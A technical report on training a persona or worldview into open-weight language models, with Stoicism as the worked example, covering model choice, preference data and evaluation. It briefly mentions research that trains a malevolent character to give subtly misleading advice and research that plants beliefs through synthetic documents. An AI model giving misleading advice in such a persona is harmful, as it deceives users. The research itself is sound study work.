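# Training a persona or worldview into an open-weight language model, and testing that it took

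## What it means to train a viewpoint into a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and train it further on text they choose. Such a model is called open-weight. Further training can give it a viewpoint, which may be a persona or a worldview. A persona is the character the model speaks as, including its manner, traits and professed values. A worldview is a connected set of beliefs about what is real, what can be known and what matters, and it shows in the model's answers on many subjects.

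Models with the same persona can have different worldviews. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that share a helpful and harmless assistant persona, but one treats human nature as good and the other treats it as selfish. When a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, one model may encourage forgiveness and the other caution. Their shared persona doesn't explain this difference.

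### Who does this, and why

Companies that make commercial assistants routinely train viewpoints into them. Anthropic says in its *persona selection model* announcement that it trains its assistant, Claude, to respond warmly and to have good character generally. OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec, its published description of desired behaviour. Because the laboratories have not disclosed their full methods, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open method, described in *Open Character Training*, and used it to train eleven characters, from poetic to malevolent, into three small open-weight models.

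Social scientists instead want a model that answers as a particular population would, such as a party's voters or the people of one country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the spread of human answers to each question in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, as a target and finetunes a model towards it. Other people want an assistant that speaks from the viewpoint of a religion or a school of philosophy. In *StoicLLM*, Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026) trained two small models on Seneca and Epictetus. Their experiment comes up again below because it is so close to the running example.

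Safety researchers train viewpoints into models to study how models acquire and lose values. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) is about risk aversion, which some philosophers want AI agents to have because it would make deals with misaligned agents more feasible. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trains a model to follow a written constitution, then examines what happens to its character when later training rewards misbehaviour.

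### From text prediction to an assistant

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn, the answer's probability is 0.01. For an answer of several hundred tokens, the product is too small to work with easily, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is called the log-likelihood. It is about −4.6 in this example, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer. Most training methods in this field work by raising or lowering log-likelihoods.

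A base model has been trained only to predict text, using a very large body of it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires modelling the people in it; continuing a Barack Obama speech convincingly, for example, requires some model of Obama. A base model can therefore produce many characters. It can even serve as a rough assistant if the prompt opens with sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. One early prompt of this kind used fourteen conversations. An instruct model is a base model trained further on dialogues so that the helpful assistant becomes its default character.

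On this account, a base model can probably already produce a Stoic character, and finetuning only has to make that character the default. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but it suggests why a few hundred examples can change a model's voice so much.

An instruct model also already has a viewpoint. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a psychological questionnaire about the world to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The base version scored within the human range on whether the world is good, safe and alive, and the instruct version scored below that range on all three. This is only one pair of models and one questionnaire, but it shows that training a new viewpoint into an instruct model means overwriting an existing one.

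### The tools

Supervised finetuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The trainer collects example texts or answers and adjusts the model's weights to make each one more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples. For example, if they show what a Stoic would write, the model has to generalize from them to what a Stoic would refuse to write.

A preference pair supplies some of that missing information. It consists of a prompt, a chosen answer that training should make more likely, and a rejected answer that training should make less likely relative to the chosen one. Khan and colleagues used passages by Seneca and Epictetus as the chosen answers. They had a language model write a question to fit each passage, then used replies from small untrained models to the same questions as the rejected answers. Each pair therefore contrasts an ancient Stoic with an ordinary chatbot, and the two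 differ in many ways besides doctrine.

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. A LoRA adapter reduces this because the trainer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64, the size that Maiya and colleagues used, adds two thin matrices with about 524,000 numbers between them, or 3 per cent of the original count. The trainer can also detach the adapter to recover the original model, which makes before-and-after comparisons easy.

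The answers are then graded, usually by a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric. Khan and colleagues used three judges from different companies, each of which scored eight criteria from 1 to 5, for a total between 8 and 40. The judges largely agreed on which models were better but gave very different scores, with an average total of 29.29 from the Gemini judge and 20.04 from the Claude judge. So a score from one judge means little by itself, and a difference between two models under the same judge is more informative. Even that comparison could mislead if the judges share a bias, a possibility that Khan and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out.

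### A style, a role and a held view

Suppose a user tells a supposedly Stoic model that she has lost a promotion. Three quite different models could give her a reply that sounds right.

Three models might give a user Stoic-sounding advice about a promotion. The first has only the style. It produces solemn maxims about fortune and virtue, but its advice assumes that she cannot be happy without the promotion, which a Stoic would deny. The second produces correct Stoic doctrine only when prompted to be a Stoic. When she returns the next day without that prompt and asks for help with a career plan, its answer measures a good life by salary and rank. The third has the Stoic viewpoint trained in. Its career plan treats salary as worth having but unnecessary for a good life, even though nobody has mentioned philosophy.

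The rubric in *StoicLLM* partly separates style from doctrine, with six criteria for philosophical content and two for voice. The trained versions of the stronger model, Qwen3 4B, often scored above 4.5 out of 5 for Stoic vocabulary and did equally well on rational self-governance, so they had learned more than words. But no model, trained or prompted, reached 2.20 on duty to the human community, a central part of Stoic ethics. Someone who read only a few replies about personal setbacks would not notice this weakness.

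Distinguishing a role from a held view takes a different kind of test. Maiya and colleagues gave their models eight variants of an instruction to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. They then used a trained classifier to predict which of the eleven characters had written each reply. Characters created by a system prompt often reverted to the generic assistant, while finetuned characters persisted best on average. I would not take this as proof that the finetuned models hold a view.

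 The classifier recognises a character by its text, manner included, and a sarcastic tone that outlasts the instruction is still a tone.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a chatbot as "role-play all the way down", with the helpful assistant as one more part that the model plays. One could therefore object to distinguishing a trained viewpoint from a role. The description may be right, but the distinction still holds, because "role" in this report means a part that a user can start with one request and end with another. Maiya and colleagues make the same distinction.

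The most developed criteria for whether a model holds a view come from work on planting false facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests for generality (the model uses the fact in tasks that only touch on it), robustness (the model keeps the belief when it is challenged or checks its own answers) and internal representations that resemble those of ordinary knowledge. One test of generality was whether a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F would use that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Another model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, applied the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A model can therefore hold a view to a greater or lesser degree, and a viewpoint made of values is harder to test than a belief about a fact.

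### What "belief" means here

In this report, a model believes a claim to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use the same functional definition and cite the philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" for a state that helps explain behaviour in this way, whether or not it is a belief in the full human sense. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind go further and hold that having beliefs is roughly the same as having behaviour that is well explained by them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) is sympathetic to this view but concedes that not all philosophers accept it. Researchers can train and test a model without settling whether interpretationism is correct.

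The functional sense of belief is useful only if beliefs predict a model's answers, and those answers might be too erratic for that. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on medical screening, a game of hidden roles and forecasts of social science experiments. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

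Small open-weight models may therefore answer too inconsistently for us to say that they believe anything. The test also concerned yes-or-no facts, and a model that estimates kidney disease risk coherently may not have coherent ethical views.

### The prompt as the baseline

The easiest way to make a model answer as a Stoic philosopher is to tell it to in a system prompt, which is standing text placed before the conversation. A few-shot prompt adds sample questions and answers. Both leave the model's weights unchanged and take minutes to edit. Training is worth doing only if it achieves something that a good prompt does not.

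Training a viewpoint into a model does not always work better than putting examples in the prompt. In *StoicLLM*, the untrained Qwen3 4B scored 27.79 out of 40 with a one-line instruction to be a Stoic philosopher. The best trained version, which used 300 examples, scored 30.92, while the untrained model with examples in its prompt scored 32.24. The weaker Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.65 with the instruction, 25.13 after training, and 26.11 with examples in its prompt. The trained models also had the one-line instruction during the test, so the scores show what training adds to a request for Stoicism but not how the trained models behave when nobody asks for it.

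One reason to train a view into a model instead of prompting it is that examples in a prompt take up space the conversation could use. Another is that models abandon prompted views more easily. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and kept the most effective. The prompted models used the fact in related tasks, much as finetuned ones did, but often abandoned it when a second model argued against it. A prompted model may also treat the view as something it was given. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when a model not trained on a false fact went along with it in the prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source.

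A fair comparison between training and prompting needs a detailed prompt, because outperforming a weak one proves little. On the survey of worldviews by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, telling models only that they were philosophers changed few answers, whereas a 171-word prompt describing a contemplative outlook shifted more than half of the positions. Training and prompting also overlap, since one common recipe is to generate answers with the viewpoint in the prompt and then train on those answers with the prompt removed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* did this with its constitution.

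### Stoicism as the running example

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BCE. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Ethics*, its central claim is that virtue is the only real good and is necessary and sufficient for happiness. The Stoics called health and wealth "indifferents" because happiness does not depend on them, though it is reasonable to prefer them to sickness and poverty. In the Stoic view, emotions such as fear and envy either are false judgements or arise from them, so a perfectly wise person would not feel them but would still have feelings that accord with reason. Epictetus held that only our own choices are fully in our power, and that good and evil lie only in those choices. A virtuous life includes carrying out one's duties to family, profession and city, and according to Sedley (2005), in *Stoicism*, the wise form one community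 under natural law wherever they live. The Stoics thought perfect wisdom extremely rare, but progress towards it possible and urgent.

Epicureanism, Cynicism, Aristotelian ethics and modern self-help share much of Stoicism's vocabulary and many of its conclusions, but they differ from it on identifiable questions. Modern self-help also overlaps with a recent revival of Stoicism linked to cognitive behavioural therapy. A model could drift into any of these viewpoints and still sound Stoic.

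The surviving texts make the drift more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no complete work by any of the school's first three heads survives, and the Roman authors whose works do survive wrote mainly about ethics. A training set drawn only from these Roman works will contain a good deal of advice on grief and anger, and much less of the physics and logic that the early Stoics thought belonged with their ethics.

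The trainer first chooses a starting model and writes down the target viewpoint, because these two decisions determine what data is needed. The trainer then builds the data and trains the model, either by imitation alone or with preference pairs. Finally, the trainer tests whether the model holds the target viewpoint, whether it has learned a similar one instead, and what else the training changed.

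## Choosing the model to start from

Developers often release both a base and an instruct version of the same open-weight model, so a trainer has to choose a version as well as a model family. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, gives the same instruction to both versions of Ministral 3 3B, a small model. The base version continues the instruction as if it were a passage of text, while the instruct version answers it.

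A base model has no fixed assistant character to overcome, but the training data must teach it to converse, including how to answer a question and then stop, as well as teach it Stoicism. An instruct model can already converse, but it also has values and a habit of neutrality from its earlier training. If a user asks whether pleasure is good, it will often survey several schools of thought and leave the user to decide. A Stoic would say that pleasure is not a good, so the new training has to break that habit as well as teach the Stoic answer.

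General ability is a weak reason to prefer either the base or the instruct version of a model. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, finetuned a small model from both starting points and got similar results except in coding, which the instruct version's post-training (the training that turns a base model into an instruct model) had probably already improved. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) compared the two versions of three models under identical training. The instruct versions learned faster but finished only about 2 per cent ahead on average.

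Neither experiment taught a viewpoint. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) comes closer, though it draws out personas by removing some of a model's weights instead of finetuning. The instruct version of Llama 2 13B was no harder to change this way than the base version. On a measure of wealth-seeking, one variant of the technique reached 70.5 per cent with the instruct model and 66.0 per cent with the base model, and another reached 65.0 and 64.5 per cent. These results cover only one trait and an old model.

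### What post-training does to a model's outlook

The comparison of Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training used the Primals Inventory, a questionnaire about the general character of the world. The model responds to each of 18 statements with one of six degrees of agreement, scored from 0 to 5. Six statements measure whether the respondent sees the world as safe and cooperative or dangerous and cut-throat, seven whether they see it as enticing or dull, and five whether they see it as alive and intentional or mechanical and indifferent. A fourth scale, for whether they see the world as good overall, combines 15 of the 18 statements. In a sample of 5,171 adults, the average scores were 2.88 for safe, 3.83 for enticing, 3.01 for alive and 3.35 for good.

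Lopez-Sola and colleagues put each statement to the models separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The base model has no chat format, so they wrote each statement into a plain transcript with labelled speakers. The base model's answers varied more from run to run, and the team gave it the questionnaire 20 times instead of 10. Post-training lowered every score except the one for enticing, which did not change significantly.

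The lower score for "alive" matters for a Stoic model because the ancient Stoics thought the cosmos was a living being ordered by reason. The Epicureans thought it consisted of atoms moving in a void without providence, so an instruct model that describes the world as mechanical and indifferent starts closer to their physics. It could learn to give Stoic advice about anger without adopting the Stoic view of the cosmos behind that advice.

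Choosing a different instruct model may not help much. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models from six laboratories a second survey, with 42 questions and 119 possible positions on subjects such as free will, the source of morality and the grounds of knowledge. All eight models agreed, in every run, on whether to endorse 53 of those positions. The survey has no human norms, and the Llama pair did not take it, so the results cannot show whether post-training produced the agreement.

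The Llama comparison also can't show which part of post-training changed the model's outlook, because Meta combined several methods. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests may come to describe the world as more dangerous, but they did not test this. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that the shift from base to instruct on cultural and personal norms differs across model families, and tentatively attributes this to differences in what developers train for. For example, Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 emphasizes helpfulness and safety, while Mistral presents its 7B instruct model mainly as a demonstration of finetuning. A trainer should therefore test the specific base and instruct models they are considering.

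### Whether the old views are still there

A lower questionnaire score could mean that post-training erased an outlook or only made it less likely to appear. Persona vectors offer a way to investigate which happened. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of possible activations that corresponds to a trait, such as rudeness. Adding a rudeness vector to the activations while the model writes should make its answers ruder.

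Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted these vectors from 17 snapshots of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers published copies saved during training. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. For each one they described a character called Alex who had the trait, then an Alex who had its opposite, and asked the model to continue sentences about what he would do. A model judge discarded incoherent continuations and those that did not express the intended character. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining continuations of each kind and subtracted one average from the other:

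v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation with its opposite)

To steer a model, they scaled v to a fixed fraction of one layer's usual activation size and added it to that layer's activations. The judge then scored answers to neutral prompts from 0 to 100 for the trait, with and without the vector. The steering effect was the difference between the two scores.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. The earliest vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means identical directions). Even so, vectors from early snapshots could steer the finished instruct model, which is good evidence that post-training had not erased the traits.

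Post-training did weaken the vectors' steering effects. The researchers applied the base model's vectors to copies of OLMo saved after each stage. Supervised finetuning reduced the effect only for rudeness. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell at the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs. The final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. In a second model, Apertus 8B, the researchers again found early vectors that survived post-training, but they tested only the final instruct version, so the evidence that most of the weakening happens during DPO comes from OLMo alone.

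*Value Drifts* (2025) seems to disagree. It found that supervised finetuning largely sets a model's values and that preference training on widely used datasets barely changes them. It attributes this to the chosen and rejected answers expressing similar values. When the researchers built pairs whose values differed widely, preference training could override the values set by finetuning. The two findings are compatible if preference training changes whatever the chosen and rejected answers consistently differ in. Pairs that contrast harmful answers with harmless ones would then suppress evil without altering a model's views on other subjects, such as tradition.

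None of the four traits is a worldview, and humour had barely become extractable from OLMo by the end of pretraining, so a Stoic direction may not exist in every model. Starting from a base model doesn't entirely remove the assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the direction associated with that character in two instruct models and added it to their base versions, which then tended to complete openings such as "My job is to" in the voice of helpful kinds of people. A base model trained on Stoic advice could also drift towards that helpful character.

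### Whether the model can still take another side

The starting model must also be able to argue for a view that its developer did not favour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied how training can damage this ability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite sides of a cultural value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each of six values, they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, making twelve copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

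They then measured three things on questions left out of the training. The first was how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt named no side. They also measured whether it could follow an instruction to answer from either side, and whether it could recognise which answer expressed which side. A question counted as a success on these last two measures only if the model got both sides right. The results for Llama 3.1 under supervised finetuning were:

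| Share of questions | Before training | After training towards one side | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the first effect default collapse. The loss of instruction-following is more worrying for someone who wants to retrain the model, but the multiple-choice test exaggerates it. When the models answered in their own words, a judge rated how well they followed an instruction to argue the side they weren't trained on, where 4 meant they ignored it and 7 meant they followed it fully. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the models still mostly argued the side they were asked to. The recovery in the last column may also be partly due to wording, because the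 recognition questions resembled the test instructions.

An instruct model's firm position on a disputed question may reflect only a moderate preference among the people who rated its answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then trained Llama 3.1 to earn high rewards. Under the strongest training pressure, Llama chose the favoured side 92 per cent of the time when the simulated raters were unanimous and 93 per cent when they split 75 to 25. When they split 55 to 45, it still chose the favoured side 70 per cent of the time.

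These experiments used deliberately one-sided training, and some of their starting models had already been through post-training, so the results cannot show how much a particular instruct model has lost. Earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues, which Dierking and colleagues cite, directly compared released instruct models with their base models and found the instruct models less steerable across a broad set of tasks. That is a good reason to start from a base model if the trainer has enough data to teach it to converse.

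### Why prior knowledge matters

A small dataset covers only a small part of a viewpoint. Three hundred passages of 200 words each come to 60,000 words, less than many novels. If most of them concern grief and anger, they won't teach the model what Stoics thought about fate or about duties to strangers. On those subjects the model has to rely on its pretraining. If that included a good deal about Stoicism, the passages can prompt the model to bring in the rest of the doctrine. Otherwise it will probably fill the gaps with whatever sounds similar, such as modern self-help.

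Differences in prior knowledge may help explain why, in *StoicLLM*, an untuned Qwen model outscored every tuned Llama model, although Qwen may simply have been more capable. A second experiment by Dierking and colleagues also suggests that prior knowledge matters. It used survey questions that very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans answer in opposite ways. Before training, the model could match the answers to the groups on 13 per cent of these questions, compared with 76 per cent for the cultural values. After training on one group's answers and then on recognition, it reached 64 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the cultural values, even though the political training set was larger (345 questions, against at most 254 for any one cultural value). The political questions may just be harder, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge, but it shows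 that training on a few hundred examples may leave a large gap.

A trainer who has to use a model with little prior knowledge of the doctrine will need data that explains it, as well as sample answers that apply it.

### A check before training

Before building any data, a trainer can test what each candidate model already knows about Stoicism with about 20 questions, including some on subjects that the planned data will hardly cover. The prompt asks the model to argue for the Stoic answer and includes two or three sample answers on other subjects. A judge model then scores each reply for Stoic doctrine and, separately, for coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a similar measure called the pass rate, the share of replies that score at least 50 out of 100 for the intended character. They combined 20 questions with five versions of the character description, which gave 100 replies per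 trait.

The test is worth running with two prompts, one that only asks for a Stoic answer and one that sets out the main Stoic doctrines. A model that does well only with the second can argue the view but lacks detailed knowledge of it. A model that does badly with both is a poor candidate, whether it can't follow the doctrine or keeps giving neutral surveys instead of arguing the view.

The trainer should also ask for an Epicurean answer to the same questions. For example, Stoics thought a wise person would take part in politics unless something prevented it, while Epicureans advised staying out unless forced in. A model that gives the same answer under both names has only a general idea of ancient wisdom. Another test, adapted from Dierking and colleagues, is to show the model one answer from each school and ask which is Stoic, then ask again with the answers in reverse order.

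Base models need a different format, such as a description of a Stoic character followed by an unfinished sentence about what he would do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to elicit the evil character from OLMo's base model using three formats. 72 per cent of the pairs of continuations passed their filter when the prompt was a character description, 28 per cent when it was a story and 14 per cent when it was a dialogue. Because results can vary this much with the format, a low score in one format is weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

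Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. If 70 of 100 replies pass, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two models with that score is about 6.5 points. The true uncertainty is larger because replies to the same question tend to be similar. The trainer should also read a sample of the replies, since a judge can pass a reply that sounds solemn but doesn't express the doctrine.

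### Making the choice

1. Start with size. Model weights usually take two bytes each, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB of memory just to load, and a 70-billion-parameter model about 140 GB. A LoRA adapter saves memory during training, but the original weights still have to fit, unless the trainer compresses them. Choose the largest model that you can afford to train several times, because the first dataset will probably need changes.

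2. Read the licence before doing any work. Check that it allows you to release a finetuned version and to use it commercially if you plan to. If a model will write some of the training data, check that its terms allow training on its output. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 sets conditions on how people name and distribute models built from it.

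3. Run the check on the models that remain. Prefer the one that argues the target view best from a short prompt and can tell it from its neighbours, and ignore differences of a few points.

4. Use the instruct version if you have only a few hundred examples, since they are unlikely to teach both conversation and a philosophy. Consider the base version if it clearly argues the view better and you have enough dialogue data to train it to converse. Some developers, including OLMo's, also publish the model as it stood after supervised finetuning and before DPO. That version can already converse and has not been through the stage that did most to suppress evil and sycophancy in OLMo, though *Value Drifts* gives reason to expect that it already has values of its own.

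## Specifying the viewpoint and building the training data

To build the training data, the trainer needs a written specification that lists the view's core commitments, works out what follows from them in ordinary cases, states what the view denies, and names the questions on which similar views disagree with it. An instruction like "Answer as a Stoic" is too short, because a person or model following it will fill in the rest from memory, and most people remember Stoicism mainly as staying calm.

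### A short specification for the Stoic example

Core commitments:

- Virtue is the only good and vice the only evil, and virtue is enough for happiness.
- Health, money and reputation are indifferents. It is reasonable to prefer them and work for them, as long as this doesn't mean acting badly.
- Fear, anger, envy and grief rest on the mistaken judgement that an indifferent is good or evil.
- A providential reason orders the world, and everything that happens belongs to that order.
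- All people form one community, and each of us has duties to family, city and strangers.

In ordinary cases:

- Someone who misses a promotion has lost something worth having, but her happiness doesn't depend on it.
- Someone whose father is ill should find him good care and spend time with him, because a son owes him that whether or not he recovers.
- Someone whose manager wants a false report should refuse, even at the cost of the job.

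Denials:

- Pleasure is not a good.
- Anger is never appropriate, even in moderation.
- Peace of mind is a result of living well and not the reason for it.
- Accepting fate does not mean doing nothing.

Close neighbours:

| Neighbour | Question that separates it | Stoic answer | Neighbour's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epicureanism | Why be just? | Justice is good in itself | Injustice brings fear, and a just life is more pleasant |
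| Cynicism | Is there any reason to prefer wealth to poverty? | Yes, though neither affects happiness | No, possessions get in the way of virtue |
| Aristotelian ethics | Can terrible luck ruin a good person's happiness? | No | Yes, because happiness also needs some external goods |
| Modern self-help | Why control your emotions? | To judge correctly and act well | To feel better and get more of what you want |

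The specification needs the denials and the table, which are easy to leave out, because positive statements alone rarely rule out a similar viewpoint. An Epicurean would agree that people shouldn't chase wealth, and a self-help author would agree that people should focus on what they can control.

The specification also has to settle disputes within the school. Aristo of Chios, an early Stoic, denied that there was any reason to prefer health to sickness, and many modern Stoics drop the belief in providence. Either side of such a dispute can be a reasonable choice, but a dataset that mixes both sides will teach the model to contradict itself.

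### Open Character Training, step by step

In November 2025, Maiya and colleagues published a full recipe for turning a specification into training data. Each specification, which they call a constitution, contains about ten handwritten statements. These are in the first person, which suits a model that will play the character directly. One statement for their humorous character begins "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". A Stoic version might include "I treat money as worth having, but I never speak as if a good life depends on it." The team revised the wording after testing early models, and other trainers will probably need to do the same.

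For each statement in the constitution, the researchers wrote five prompts by hand and had Llama 3.3 70B write 45 similar ones, which gave about 500 prompts per character. They also added LIMA, a public set of general instructions. The prompts written for the constitution greatly reduced the amount of data the model needed. Many of these prompts are unrelated to the trait. One prompt for the over-apologetic character is "Explain entropy simply", so the model had to learn to be apologetic even when explaining physics.

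A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, then wrote the chosen answers. Its system prompt contained the whole constitution and an instruction to express the constitution's traits without mentioning them or adding disclaimers. Giving the teacher a name and describing it as a new AI system made it take on the character more readily. GLM writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers wrote the opening sentence of that reasoning, about wanting to match its traits. They left the system prompt and the reasoning out of the training data.

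The student (the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answered the same prompts with no special instructions, and its answers became the rejected ones. The distillation stage trains the student on these pairs with DPO, so that it learns to behave as the teacher did without needing the constitution in its prompt.

The student then wrote data for a further stage, introspection. The researchers put the constitution back in its system prompt and gave it ten requests, including ones for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, a diary entry about its values, and a letter to an earlier version of itself. It answered each request 1,000 times, producing 10,000 self-reflections. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. It was free to discuss any topic in half of them and was invited to reflect on itself in the rest. Shorter conversations lacked creativity, and longer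 ones often became too esoteric to follow.

| | Distillation | Introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teach the behaviour that the constitution describes | Add detail that the constitution leaves out |
| Data | Teacher's answers paired with the student's own | 10,000 self-reflections and 2,000 self-conversations |
| Average size | About 6 million tokens | About 8 million tokens |
| Method | DPO, with β (which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point) at 0.1 | SFT, one pass through the data |
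| Adapter and batch size | LoRA of rank 64, 32 examples per batch | The same |

To keep training stable during distillation, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities. To improve generalization, they also added an imitation term, with a weight of 0.1, that directly raises the probability of the chosen answers. For both stages, the paper gives the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, as 5⁻⁵. This is probably a misprint for 5 × 10⁻⁵, and copying it literally would make the training steps about six times too large. Finally, they merged the adapters from the two stages into one.

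The introspection stage draws on earlier findings that a model picks up a persona's traits from text written by a model with the same origin, even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. Synthetic documents implying that AI assistants hold certain beliefs had also changed what assistants appeared to believe. The student's reflections contained details that weren't in the constitution. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The self-conversations had much more varied prose than the reflections, which made the trained model less repetitive.

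In one example, the humorous Llama still answered a request for a haiku with a conventional poem about snow after distillation, and wrote a comic one about popcorn only after the extra introspection stage. Maiya and colleagues also found that the full recipe produced more persistent characters than distillation alone. They did not vary the amount or source of the introspective data, so it is unclear why it helps.

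Introspection is riskier for a philosophy than for a sense of humour. If the student wrongly learns during distillation that Stoicism means suppressing emotion, thousands of its reflections may repeat the mistake, and supervised training on them will make it more likely. A trainer should therefore test the distilled student on the questions in the table of neighbours before generating any reflections, and should filter the reflections afterwards.

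A statement in the constitution can also affect answers that its author may not have meant it to affect. The malevolent character's constitution included a statement about giving plausible but misleading advice, so many of the chosen answers to LIMA's general questions were subtly wrong. A Stoic statement that pain is not an evil could similarly affect answers about pain relief.

### PoliTune: political data from a larger model

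Most of the eleven characters differ more in manner than in doctrine. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) had earlier built data for viewpoints that differ in content, those of the American political right and left. They took posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from Democratic forums on Reddit. They used Llama 3 70B to discard posts that were low-quality or did not express the intended politics, and then to write a matching instruction for each remaining post, with the post serving as the answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones.

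Because many posts were badly argued and inconsistent in style, the researchers also had Llama write two answers to each instruction, one supporting the intended side and one opposing it. They used 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO.

The two answers in a pair could have very similar wording. In one right-leaning pair, both answers claim that President Biden's policies have had a "multitude" of consequences for millions of Americans, but the chosen answer calls the consequences devastating and the rejected answer calls them positive. Another prompt asks how to find credible sources on geopolitical history. The chosen answer recommends the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, while the rejected one recommends fact-checking websites and the BBC. The second pair is more useful for training a worldview because it teaches the model to apply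 the view to a question that doesn't ask for a political opinion.

The researchers tested the models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. They also had GPT-4 score the models' answers to a few prompts on a scale from 0 (left) to 20 (right). Training on posts without instructions shifted the models inefficiently. Both the instruction data and the preference pairs moved them in the intended direction.

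The models trained on pairs also wrote more coherently. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a model trained on posts strongly agreed, but its reason was that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy, which supports the opposite conclusion. The model trained on pairs gave a structured argument. But the pairs contained better-written answers as well as a contrast, so it's unclear from this comparison how much the contrast contributed.

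The measures were also coarse. A Mistral model trained on left-leaning posts described itself as a libertarian, and a score on a left-right scale can't show which left-wing or right-wing position a model has learned.

### Choosing the rejected answers

The rejected answers in Open Character Training are the student's default replies, and those in *PoliTune* argue the opposite view. A trainer could also use a neutral evasion or the answer that a close neighbour would give. Suppose a user has found that his business partner lied about their accounts, and asks whether it is right to be angry. The chosen answer might be:

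> No. Anger assumes that he has taken something you need for a good life, and he hasn't. He has cost you money and made himself a worse person. Correct the accounts, end the partnership if you can't trust him, and sue if you have to, but do it because it is just.

| Source | Rejected answer | What the contrast can teach |
|---|---|---|
| The model's default | "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this. Your anger is completely valid. Here are five steps you can take..." | To drop the assistant's usual habits |
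| A neutral evasion | "Philosophers disagree. Aristotle thought anger was sometimes right, and the Stoics thought it never was. Only you can decide." | To commit to an answer |
| An opposing view | "Yes, and use it. Make him regret what he did. People respect you only when crossing you costs them something." | The general direction of the view |
| A close neighbour (Aristotelian) | "Yes, within limits. He has taken something you need for a good life. Correct the accounts, end the partnership if you can't trust him, and sue if you have to, but don't let your anger exceed the wrong." | That anger rests on a false judgement about what a good life needs |

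Default answers are easy to collect, and they contain whatever the model currently gets wrong. But this one differs from the Stoic answer in sympathy, format and opening words as well as doctrine, so the model could learn to stop apologising and writing lists while still treating the anger as justified.

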